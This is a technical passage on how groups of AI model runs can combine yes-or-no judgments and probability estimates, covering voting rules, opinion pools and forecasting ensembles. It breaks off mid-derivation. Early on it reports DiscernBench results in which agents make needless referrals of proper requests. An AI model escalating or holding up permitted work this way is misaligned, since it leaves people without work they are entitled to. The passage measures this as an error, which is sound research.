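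*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. In its 2,400 cases, based on accident reports and similar records, an agent must carry out a superior's request, refuse it or refer it upwards. In one arrangement, a single specialist judged whether the request broke policy, hid some harm or needed oversight. In another, three specialists took one criterion each, and a final model decided after reading their reports. Splitting the criteria lowered average accuracy across eight models from 59.9 to 55.5 per cent and raised needless referrals from 15.8 to 28.3 per cent. Accuracy fell for six of the models and rose for two.

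Each specialist also recommended a decision on the whole request, so Sheshanarayana and Magar could compare the final model's decisions with a majority vote on those recommendations. When the specialists disagreed, the final model was more accurate than the vote with all eight models, by 1 to 42 points, but with most of them it also made more needless referrals. It often followed a lone specialist's recommendation. Mistral-Small-24B did so in 70 per cent of cases when the lone specialist recommended referring the request, but in only 0.2 per cent when the lone specialist recommended complying.

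Sheshanarayana and Magar treat this as a distortion of majority rule, but a premise-based procedure would do much the same. If one violation is enough to bar a request, one specialist who finds a violation should prevail. The weakness is false alarms. Three specialists who each wrongly flag one in ten proper requests will together hold up 27 per cent of proper requests, unless several agents vote on each criterion.

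### When the parts do not settle the whole

All of this assumes that the answers to the sub-questions determine the answer to the main question. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that not every agenda divides into premises and conclusions. Even List's example divides imperfectly. His experts judge whether particle pollution exceeds a certain level, and whether that level would raise the risk of respiratory disease. If they say yes to both, the risk is higher. If they find that pollution is below the level, the risk could still be higher, because something else might raise it. A pipeline that returned "no added risk" in that case would be giving an answer that the premises don't support.

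Defenders of pipelines can reply that the split no longer has to be fixed. In Anthropic's research system, an *orchestrator*, or lead agent, divides the question, reads what its subagents find and sends out more of them if something is missing. This system beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal tests. But that comparison did not include several agents voting on whole answers, and Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to the agents' ability to process more text between them. It also considers the design a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between the parts, which are the hardest to split.

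An orchestrator can repair a bad split only if it recognises one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) states that a sound check would accept a proposed split only when correct answers to the parts guarantee a correct answer to the whole, even if it rejects some good splits that are hard to verify. A statute or the rules of arithmetic can provide that guarantee, but nothing does for a question like "why did sales fall?" Meyerson and colleagues have tried letting agents propose splits and vote on them, with promising early results, but they tested this on multiplying large numbers, where valid splits are well known.

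Revision also creates a new source of error, because early answers now determine which questions are asked later. If the first panel wrongly finds no written contract, the orchestrator may never ask about a spoken one, and voting on the remaining questions won't correct the omission. As a safeguard that adds little compute, the designer can also give a few runs the undivided question. If they keep rejecting the pipeline's conclusion, the designer should look for a missing premise before trusting either answer.

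## Other rules that guarantee a consistent verdict

Premise-based voting works only if someone can say which questions are the premises. Other rules don't need that division. Some require more than a bare majority, others settle the questions one at a time, and others choose only among judgment sets that are already consistent. All of them give consistent results in the case of the three judges, but not all produce the same verdict.

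### Requiring more than a majority

A *quota rule* accepts a proposition only if the share of members who support it exceeds a set threshold. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows which thresholds guarantee consistency. If the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has k propositions, a threshold of (k − 1)/k is enough. For the court, k is three, so the threshold is two thirds.

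To see why, suppose more than two thirds of the members accept P, more than two thirds accept Q and more than two thirds accept not-R. Then fewer than a third reject any given one of these, so the members who reject at least one cannot make up the whole group. Someone must therefore accept all three, which no consistent member does.

A supermajority rule can leave propositions undecided. Among three judges, "more than two thirds" means all of them, and no finding in the contract case has more than two votes, so the court decides nothing. Larger agendas make deadlock more likely. If a committee of 41 runs judges twenty findings and also whether all twenty are true, the largest minimal inconsistent set has 21 propositions, so a finding needs 40 votes. If each run independently accepts a given true finding with probability 0.95, the committee will accept it only 39 per cent of the time, whereas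 a bare majority would accept it almost every time.

The thresholds can differ between propositions. By the same count, the thresholds for P, Q and not-R only have to add up to two. A court could require more than three quarters for a valid contract and for a breach, and a bare majority for everything else. The three judges would then find the defendant not liable and leave the contract and the breach open. This is the conclusion-based verdict, but a court using this rule can also publish a finding on a premise when support is strong enough.

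### Settling the questions in order

Dietrich and List also describe sequential rules, in which earlier judgments constrain later ones. The group takes the questions in a fixed order and votes on each, unless its earlier results already settle the answer. The result is always consistent, but it can depend on the order:

| Order | Result for the three judges |
|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | Valid contract and breach, so liable |
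| Liability, contract, breach | Not liable, valid contract, so no breach |
| Liability, breach, contract | Not liable, breach, so no valid contract |

Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the verdict. A fixed order makes most sense when the questions arrive over time, as for the party that votes on taxes in January and on defence in June. It also suits a committee that publishes a long report in instalments and cannot take back the early ones, although all the later instalments must then be consistent with any mistake in the first.

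Under the *ranked agenda rule*, described in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, the group considers judgments from most to least supported and accepts each one unless it conflicts with those already accepted. This doesn't settle the three judges' case, because P, Q and not-R are tied at two votes each.

### Minimising disagreement

A *distance-based rule* compares whole judgment sets. The best-known version, which Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) study in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, defines the distance between two sets as the number of questions on which they differ. It picks the consistent set with the smallest total distance from the members' sets.

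| Possible group judgment | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid contract, breach, liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Valid contract, no breach, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No valid contract, breach, not liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No valid contract, no breach, not liable | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The contradictory majority judgments would have a total of only 3, but the rule excludes them. That leaves a three-way tie. The court could break it in favour of the most senior judge, which violates anonymity, or in favour of the defendant, which treats the two verdicts unequally.

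It could also give the questions different weights. If disagreement about liability counts for less than disagreement about a premise, the first judgment set wins and the defendant is liable. If it counts for more, the second and third sets tie for first place, so the defendant is not liable, but the tie leaves undecided which premise fails. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing between premise-based and conclusion-based voting.

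One argument for the lower weight is the objection in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* that counting differences treats every question alike, although only some are logically tied to others. Judges 1 and 2 disagree about the breach, and their disagreement about liability follows from that, yet the table counts both. The *geodesic distance* avoids this by counting the steps between consistent sets, where each step joins two sets with no other consistent set between them. By this measure, the totals in the table become 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the court finds the defendant liable.

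Exact ties are rarer in larger committees. Suppose 14 of 41 runs accept both premises, 11 accept only the contract, 14 accept only the breach and 2 accept neither. The majorities are 25 for a valid contract, 28 for a breach and 27 against liability. In a dilemma like this one, the distance-based rule reverses the smallest of the three majorities, so the committee finds a breach but no valid contract and no liability.

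Now suppose that four of the runs that accepted only the breach reject it instead. Support for the breach falls to 24, the smallest majority, so the rule now reverses the finding on the breach and declares the contract valid. The rule violates independence because its finding on the contract has changed although no run has changed its judgment on the contract. According to Dietrich and List, distance-based rules satisfy the other five conditions of their 2026 theorem, at least until a tie has to be broken. The version that counts the questions on which judgments differ also follows the majority on every question whenever the majority judgments are consistent.

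The ranked agenda rule gives the same results as the distance-based rule on the court's agenda, but the two can differ on other agendas. In an example from *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, 17 members judge Q, (P and Q), (P and R), (P and S) and an unrelated claim. Thirteen accept Q, eleven reject (P and Q), and ten accept each of (P and R) and (P and S). These majorities conflict, because (P and R) together with Q implies (P and Q). The ranked agenda rule keeps the two largest majorities and reverses those for (P and R) and (P and S), which produces 37 disagreements with the members' judgments. The distance-based rule reverses only the majority against (P and Q), which produces 36.

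The verdict that disagrees least with the runs is not necessarily the correct one. Suppose both premises are true and each run in a large committee judges each premise correctly with probability p, independently. About a share p of the runs then accept each premise, and a share 1 − p² reject liability. The distance-based rule correctly finds liability only if 1 − p² < p, which requires p to exceed about 0.618. When p is between 0.5 and 0.618, the rule instead reverses a correct finding on one of the premises and finds the defendant not liable, whereas premise-based voting correctly finds liability.

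### Adopting one member's answer

In *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*, Endriss and Grandi (2014) propose the shortcut of looking for the closest judgment set only among those the members submitted. The *average-voter rule* picks the member with the smallest total distance from everyone. The *majority-voter rule* picks the member closest to the majority judgments. The three judges tie under both rules.

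The majority-voter rule takes slightly less computation than the average-voter rule but can choose an outlier. In one of Endriss and Grandi's examples, 23 voters decide on five issues. Ten accept only the second and third, ten accept only the fourth and fifth, two accept only the first, and one accepts all but the first. A majority rejects each issue, so the majority-voter rule adopts the view of the two who accept only the first, which has a total of 65 disagreements with the other voters. The average-voter rule adopts the view of one of the groups of ten, with a total of 48. Under both rules, the total is never more than twice the smallest possible for a consistent outcome.

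Endriss and Grandi also note that the rules that are consistent under every possible constraint are exactly those that copy one member's answer. This matters when a designer cannot write the constraints down. Nobody can list every way in which two paragraphs of a market analysis might conflict, but if each run's analysis is coherent, the one the committee copies will be too. Universal Self-Consistency, a sampling method that Sakai and colleagues mention among earlier work, uses a version of this idea by having the model pick the most coherent of its candidate answers.

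The drawback is that members can no longer correct one another question by question. If a report has 100 findings and each of 41 runs independently has a 95 per cent chance of getting each finding right, there is a 78 per cent chance that no run gets all 100 right. A majority vote on each finding would almost certainly get them all right.

### Computing the closest consistent answer

A computer can easily count votes or derive a conclusion from premises, but finding the closest consistent judgment set is much harder. Endriss and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for the complexity class Θ₂ᵖ, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If the conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the agenda. *Hunting for Tractable Languages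 for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) reports the same level of hardness for all the rules it considers.

This is less serious for most AI committees than it sounds. The rule needs only the vote totals, so adding runs barely lengthens the calculation, and the difficulty depends on the number of connected questions. Twenty independent premises give about a million consistent sets, and a computer can try them all. Sixty give about 10¹⁸, so the designer needs a solver, a program that searches for the best solution without trying every one. Endriss and colleagues show how to state the problem for such a program. Each proposition becomes a variable worth 0 or 1, and three inequalities express the legal doctrine: R ≤ P, R ≤ Q and P + Q ≤ R + 1. Their result concerns the worst case and does not predict how long a solver will take on a particular agenda.

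Researchers on language models have developed much the same method. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built BeliefBank, which stores a model's yes-or-no answers about everyday things, such as whether a swallow is a bird and whether it has gills. A solver then flips the answers that clash most with the rest, weighing the model's confidence in each answer against a list of constraints. If the solver used the sizes of the majorities instead of the model's confidence, and could not violate any constraint, this would be the distance-based rule.

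BeliefBank needed its constraints in advance. ConCoRD, by Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), used a second model to estimate whether pairs of candidate answers support or contradict each other, and a solver to choose the best combination. But checking pairs cannot reveal a discursive dilemma, because any two of the court's three majority findings are compatible. The solver in the more recent *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions* avoids this limit by working on whole sets of answers. All three systems repair the answers of a single model, and the solver can still change a right answer to a wrong one.

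### Synthesisers, judges and auditors

A synthesiser can also write a coherent verdict, but the verdict can vary from run to run, and nothing guarantees that the synthesiser has the properties of a written rule. Anonymity requires the same verdict whichever report comes first. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, cites evidence that models' votes depend on the order in which they see the options, so a synthesiser may well violate anonymity. Monotonicity requires the verdict to stay the same when another member starts to support it, but a synthesiser might change its answer if the new supporter argues for it badly.

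A designer can avoid most of these problems by having code apply one of the rules above to the members' yes-or-no findings, and using the synthesiser only to write up the result. The code must then check that the text reports the same findings. This approach requires a written agenda, and designers often use a synthesiser because they don't have one.

Experiments compare these arrangements on accuracy, not consistency. Kaesberg tested voting, consensus and a judge model with agents built on the Llama 3 models, which are now old. Consensus did best on knowledge tasks, while voting and judges did better on logic tasks. Adding agents could improve the results, but longer discussions made them worse. Having every agent draft its own solution first also helped. Small changes in what the agents knew when they voted made little difference.

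In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace voting with inspecting the agents' reasoning. Their system, AgentAuditor, splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree, which branches where the agents' reasoning diverges. At each branching point, an auditor model reads the next few steps of each branch and chooses the better-supported one.

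They tested this in four existing multi-agent systems, using small Llama and Qwen models. These are the average scores on four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in general knowledge:

| System | Majority vote | Judge model | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Debate | 56.3% | 55.9% | 59.9% |
| DyLan | 56.0% | 55.5% | 59.4% |
| GPTSwarm | 56.7% | 55.7% | 59.8% |
| AgentPrune | 56.1% | 56.2% | 58.8% |

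An ordinary judge model was thus no better than counting votes. The auditor's advantage was clearest in cases where the majority was wrong but some agent had the right answer, which majority voting always gets wrong. The auditor found the right answer in 65 per cent of these cases on a set of school mathematics problems and 82 per cent on a set of competition problems.

Some of the gain may come from training rather than from the tree. Yang and colleagues found that the number of agents behind a branch could sway an untrained auditor, so they trained it on cases with known answers to ignore that number. When the surviving branches disagree, the auditor may also solve the problem itself and so act as another member of the committee.

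AgentAuditor is close to a sequential rule that ends by adopting one member's answer. If all three judges' opinions began with whether the contract was valid, the auditor would decide that first. If it sided with judges 1 and 2, it would remove judge 3's whole opinion from the tree, including the view that there was a breach. Judges 1 and 2 disagree about the breach, so the auditor would then have to decide between them without judge 3's vote, which had made the majority for a breach.

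## Pooling the probability estimates of several models

A judge who finds a contract valid may be certain of it or barely persuaded, and a yes-or-no vote doesn't show which. If the judges state probabilities instead, the group can combine them into a single estimate with a formula called an *opinion pool*. In the contract case this removes the contradiction, though it may return when someone has to make a decision based on the probabilities.

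Suppose the three judges are certain of their views, so every "yes" becomes a probability of 1 and every "no" a probability of 0.

| | P: valid contract | Q: breach | R: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The averages are coherent because one person could hold all three. Someone who thinks the three judges' accounts of the case are equally likely to be true gives each account a probability of 1/3. P is true in two of the accounts, Q in two and R in one, so this person gives them probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, as in the bottom row. Averaging coherent probabilities always gives a coherent result, since the laws that connect the probabilities of different events involve only sums, whereas the economists' averages conflicted because GDP is a product.

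### Thresholds and the lottery paradox

The court still has to turn these probabilities into a ruling. If it accepts every proposition with a probability above 1/2, it accepts P and Q but rejects R, as in the original contradiction. When members are certain of their views, the average is the share of votes, so this threshold is equivalent to majority voting. A threshold of two thirds prevents the contradiction, as it does under the corresponding quota rule, but none of P, Q and not-R exceeds 2/3 here, so the court again decides nothing.

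The same problem arises for a single person in the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, so each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who accepts every claim with a probability above 0.99 must accept that each ticket will lose, and also that one of them will win. The probabilities are coherent, and the contradiction comes from rounding them to yes or no. A higher threshold leads to the same contradiction in a large enough lottery.

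Kyburg kept the threshold and denied that someone who accepts each of several claims must also accept them all together. For a committee, that means giving up deductive closure. Most philosophers who write about the paradox reject the threshold instead, arguing that if a claim is very likely, we should simply believe that it is very likely. An AI committee can follow that advice more easily than a court can, by publishing its pooled probabilities. If it also has to act, it can consider only the probability of the claim on which the action depends. The court would then compare the 1/3 probability of liability with its standard of proof. This is a probabilistic version of the conclusion-based procedure.

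### Three formulas

Dietrich and List (2014) compare three pooling methods in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. In the formulas, a *world* ω is a complete description of the case, such as "valid contract, no breach", and an event A is a set of worlds. Member i's probabilities are pᵢ, and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1.

- *Linear*: p(A) = w₁p₁(A) + … + wₙpₙ(A), for every event A.
- *Geometric*: p(ω) = c · p₁(ω)^w₁ · … · pₙ(ω)^wₙ, for every world ω.
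- *Multiplicative*: p(ω) = c · p₀(ω) · p₁(ω) · … · pₙ(ω), for every world ω.

The constant c makes the probabilities of all worlds sum to 1. The function p₀ corrects for what the members knew in common. For now, we can assume it gives every world the same probability.

Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and they have equal weight. The linear pool is their average, 0.7. The geometric pool first takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for the event, √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671, and of those against it, √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224. It then divides 0.671 by the sum of the two, which gives 0.75. The calculation is easier in odds, the ratio of the probability for an event to the probability against it. The models' odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of 9 and 1 is 3, and odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.75. Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom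 of LLM Crowds* that, for yes-or-no events, the geometric pool is therefore the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The multiplicative pool multiplies the odds, which gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9.

| Two estimates | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.900 |
| 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
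| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The geometric and multiplicative pools are undefined for the three judges' original probabilities. At least one judge gives each world a probability of zero, so every product is zero and no constant can make them sum to 1. If each judge instead gives 0.97 to their own account and 0.01 to each of the other three worlds, the geometric pool is 0.62 for P, 0.62 for Q and 0.31 for R. A threshold of 1/2 still accepts P and Q but rejects R, so changing the pool does not prevent the contradiction that rounding produces.

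### What singles out each pool

Independence requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, with more than two worlds, linear pools are the only pooling rules that satisfy independence and preserve any opinion that all members share. Dietrich and List note that similar conditions typically leave only dictatorships for yes-or-no judgments, which, unlike probabilities, don't allow a value between two members' positions.

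The contrast with yes-or-no judgments depends on finely graded probabilities. According to Dietrich and List, Bradley and Wagner showed in 2012 that if every probability must come from a finite scale, such as 0, 0.1, ..., 1, dictatorships can again be the only rules left. A committee that collects and reports probabilities in steps of ten percentage points can therefore face the same restriction as one that votes yes or no.

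The theorem also requires each model's weight to be the same for every event, which is awkward if one model knows more law and another more accounting. Suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty. One model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the designer uses only the first model's estimate for the first suspect and only the second model's for the second, the pooled probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which sum to 1.4 instead of 1.

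Independence is easy to defend for single questions but not for compound ones, since there is no obvious reason why a group's probability for "snow or wind" should ignore its members' views on snow and on wind. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* therefore drops the assumption that the agenda contains every such combination, and still characterises linear pooling. In a companion paper, Dietrich and List develop a premise-based approach, which under various assumptions leads to linear pooling on the premises.

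Linear pooling also has the drawback that it can make events dependent even when every model treats them as independent. Suppose two models each treat A and B as independent. The optimistic model gives each event a probability of 0.9, so it gives "A and B" 0.81. The pessimistic model gives each event 0.1, so it gives "A and B" 0.01. The linear pool gives each event 0.5 and "A and B" 0.41, but independence would require 0.25. Learning A therefore raises the pool's probability of B from 0.5 to 0.82, although it would not change either model's probability of B.

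Whether this is an error depends on why the models disagree. For someone who thinks that one of the two models is right but cannot tell which, learning that A is true would be evidence for the optimistic model, and hence for B, so 0.41 is the right answer. If A and B are two unrelated security checks and both models are partly right about each, 0.41 is too high. The geometric pool gives 0.25 here, but Dietrich and List report that neither it nor any other multiplicative pool preserves independence in general. They add that some independence is accidental, and that a group need only preserve the independence that reflects how things are causally connected. Multiplying the pooled probabilities of the premises will give a different number from pooling the probability of the conjunction directly, so designers who use probabilities still have to choose between pooling the premises and pooling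 the conclusion.

The main attraction of the geometric pool is that it agrees with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If all the members receive the same new evidence, updating and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating, a property called *external Bayesianity*. Suppose the models at 0.9 and 0.5 both read a document that is nine times as likely to exist if the event is false as if it is true. The first model's odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5, and the second's fall from 1:1 to 1:9, a probability of 0.1.

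| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Geometric | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the linear pool, whoever decides when the members see the document can therefore influence the committee's estimate. Geometric pools prevent this, but so do some pools whose weights vary with the members' opinions. Dietrich and List concede that the further conditions needed to single out geometric pools are technical and not compelling in themselves.

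Both properties lose their appeal when the members have different evidence. Suppose several climate experts start with much lower probabilities and each reach 0.9 from private evidence. Their combined evidence supports a probability above 0.9, but a pool that preserves unanimous opinions must return 0.9. Dietrich and List therefore propose that evidence should have the same effect whether one member learns it before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only the multiplicative pools satisfy this condition.

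The function p₀ now matters, because multiplying the members' probabilities counts their shared starting point once for each member. For a yes-or-no event with shared starting odds o₀ and members' odds o₁ to oₙ, the corrected pool has odds

o₀ · (o₁/o₀) · … · (oₙ/o₀).

Each fraction measures how far one member's private evidence moved the odds. Suppose two models began at 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and each found separate evidence that raised its estimate to 0.5. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by nine, so the combined odds are 1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, a probability of 0.9. The linear and geometric pools both give 0.5. To use the formula, the designer needs the models' estimates without the evidence, and can get them by asking the models before they search.

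Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no single pooling strategy suits every occasion. They also discuss methods that produce a range. If one member gives 20 per cent and another gives 40, the group's opinion might be the whole interval between them. This keeps the disagreement visible, but the interval may be too wide to base a decision on.

### Extremising

Members of real committees share some evidence and hold some of their own, so the right pool often lies between the geometric and the multiplicative. *Extremising* means pushing a pooled estimate away from 0.5, towards 0 or 1. A simple version averages the members' log-odds and multiplies the result by a number *a*. This gives the geometric pool with equal weights when *a* is 1, and the multiplicative pool for an event that started at even odds when *a* equals the number of members. For five models that all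 give 0.7, the result is 0.70 when *a* is 1, 0.84 when *a* is 2 and 0.99 when *a* is 5.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to work on human forecasters. Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for it in 2014. Members hold partly separate information, and the probability scale is bounded, so an estimate for a near-certain event can be much too low but only slightly too high. Ranjan and Gneiting had shown in 2010 that a linear pool may need correcting even if every member is *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. In the example in the table of pools, two calibrated models have separate evidence about an event that started at even odds, and both give it 0.9. The event will happen 98.8 per cent of the time, so an average of 0.9 is too cautious.

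This argument fails when the models share evidence. If both models reached 0.9 by reading the same article, the second estimate adds no information, and raising the pool to 0.988 counts the article twice. The error grows quickly with the size of the committee. If twenty runs of one model each give 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, multiplying the odds gives a probability of 0.9997, even though the runs had the same training data and prompt. Models from different companies may also retrieve the same web pages. A designer should therefore estimate a from questions whose answers are known, and expect a value near 1 for repeated runs, though it may be below 1 if the model is overconfident.

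### How forecasting ensembles combine their estimates

Researchers have tested pools of language models most thoroughly on forecasting, because every question eventually gets an answer. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

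By this measure, the equally weighted linear pool can never do worse than its average member. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that shows why:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²,

where y is the outcome and p̄ the mean forecast. The pool's score is the average member's score minus a term for how much the members disagree, which is never negative. If the forecasts are 0.9 and 0.5 and the event happens, the members score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. The disagreement term is 0.04, and the pool scores 0.09.

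*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that the proof does not carry over to averages of log-odds. For example, if two models assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 to an event that does not happen, their average Brier score is 0.615. The linear pool scores 0.555, but the geometric pool, which averages log-odds, scores 0.826 because its estimate is closer to the overconfident model's. When the confident model is right, the geometric pool does better than the linear one.

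In 2024, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* reported that the median of twelve models' forecasts on 31 questions was statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of a crowd of 925 people. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared simple rules for pooling ten forecasts per question and found almost no difference between them. The mean scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and the mean without the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142. All three did much better than a single forecast chosen at random. A supervisor agent that worked to resolve disagreements among the forecasts did substantially better than the mean, which is some evidence that an agent can pool forecasts better than a formula.

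Because the mean and median are almost equally accurate, the designer of a committee that forecasts connected events can use the mean, which preserves coherence, and lose almost no accuracy. The median does not preserve coherence. The three judges' median probabilities are 1 for P, 1 for Q and 0 for R, which is the same contradiction that the majority vote produced.

The median has a clearer advantage over the mean when estimates have no upper limit, because one wild guess can then distort the mean badly, whereas a probability can be wrong by at most 1. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, had three vision models estimate the weights of people and small objects, and the prices of products, from photographs. The models' median was closer to the truth than 68 per cent of individual guesses on average, and it beat the mean throughout. Sampling each model repeatedly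 with more randomness brought no significant benefit. The study used only 100 items of each kind and small or older models, and none of its tasks involved forecasting.

Other researchers fit the weights to past questions. Douven asked fifteen models for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He then trained two aggregators, a logistic regression and a neural network, on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that were resolved after every model's training data ended. Both scored better than every individual model and every simple pool. The neural network did about as well as the logistic regression, which only weights the models' estimates, so the benefit seems to come from the weights.

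Douven's separation of old and new questions was essential. Over all the questions, the large commercial models appeared 35.8 per cent better than the small local ones, but on the new questions the gap was only 8.9 per cent. Part of the large models' apparent skill was probably memory of events that had already happened. A designer who fits weights to old questions may therefore give some models more weight because they were trained on the answers. The models were also substantially less accurate than the market.

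Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. They compared 70 forecasters in 16 groups on ForecastBench, which collects open questions and scores the forecasts as events unfold. In 11 of the groups, some pair of weaker models with fitted linear weights did at least as well as the group's best forecaster. These are the results for all 1,121 pairs:

| Pool | Pairs that match or beat the best forecaster | Pairs that match or beat both of their members |
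|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Fitted log-odds | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Simple mean | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds mean | 4.6% | 61.5% |

The figure of 11 groups out of 16 overstates how well pooling would work in practice, because it counts the best pair in hindsight, and a designer has to choose one in advance. The share of successful pairs is a better guide, and most pairs did worse than the best forecaster. In the main comparison, the random split also allowed parts of one compound question to fall into both the training and the test data. Larger committees gained little. With fitted linear weights, the number of successful groups was 11 for two models, 12 for three, and 11 for both four and five.

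The fitted linear pool is not strictly a linear pool, because its weights need not sum to 1. It scored best on accuracy, but it can give an event and its negation probabilities that do not sum to 1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, they would sum to 0.8. The fitted log-odds pool avoids this problem, because negating the event only reverses the sign of the log-odds. Its weights can also sum to more or less than 1, so whether it extremises depends on the fit.

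Aitchison and colleagues instead made the pooled forecast less extreme. They averaged the forecasts, then raised any average below 0.05 to 0.05 and lowered any above 0.95 to 0.95. Under their logarithmic scoring rule, a forecast of 0 for an event that happens would lose infinitely many points. They tried all 101 permitted ways of drawing five forecasts from five models on 113 questions. The best team had two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was in that team partly because its forecasts resembled the others' least. The limits are harmless when questions are separate, but they can make the forecasts for connected questions inconsistent. If thirty candidates compete for one post, each gets at least 0.05, so the probabilities add up to at least 1.5 when they should add up to at most 1.

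Fitting weights requires questions with known answers, which a committee that grades essays may not have. Qian, Sun and colleagues, in *Who can we trust?*, estimate each AI judge's reliability using only its comparisons of pairs of texts. They report that weighting the judges this way consistently beats averaging them.

### Checking forecasts for consistency

The theorems about pools assume that each member's probabilities are coherent, and language models' probabilities often are not. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, devised ten checks that a program can run before anyone knows the outcomes. Three of them, with F for the forecast, are:

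- *Negation*: F(P) + F(not-P) = 1.
- *And*: F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1.
- *Conditional*: F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q).

They measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. A set of forecasts fails if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01 on their scale, which is roughly what a trader could make if the probabilities of an event and its negation were 0.5 and 0.6. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58 per cent of the negation checks, 41 per cent of the conditional checks and 24 per cent of the "and" checks. o1-mini was one of the best reasoning models of 2024, but these failure rates are weak evidence about current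 models.

If every member passes the negation and "and" checks, the average from linear pooling passes them too, because they involve only sums and limits on sums. The average can fail the conditional check even if every member passes it, because that check involves a product. For the optimistic and pessimistic models, the average is 0.5 for A, 0.5 for "B given A" and 0.41 for "A and B", but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. The designer can avoid this by computing the conditional from the other two averages, as 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, instead of pooling it.

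The conditional check also tracked accuracy best. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, its violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation check, the figures were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be slightly more accurate. Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations do not show that removing the inconsistencies would improve the forecasts.

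Paleka and colleagues tested that directly. They built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaces its answers with the consistent set of probabilities that a trader would use to profit from their inconsistencies. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Consistency on a few checks is easy to achieve, since a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question passes the negation check.

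## Diversity among models and the accuracy of the group

The Brier-score identity for pooled forecasts is a special case of a result that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 for ensembles of neural networks. Whenever a group estimates a quantity by averaging, their result measures how much the group gains from disagreement among its members, but disagreement does not guarantee a gain when the group decides by majority vote.

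### Why averages benefit from disagreement

Let y be the true value, qᵢ member i's estimate and q̄ the average of the estimates. Each member's error has two parts, the member's distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(qᵢ − y)² = (qᵢ − q̄)² + 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y) + (q̄ − y)².

Now take the average over all members. The middle term disappears, because the members' distances from their own average sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives the *ambiguity decomposition*:

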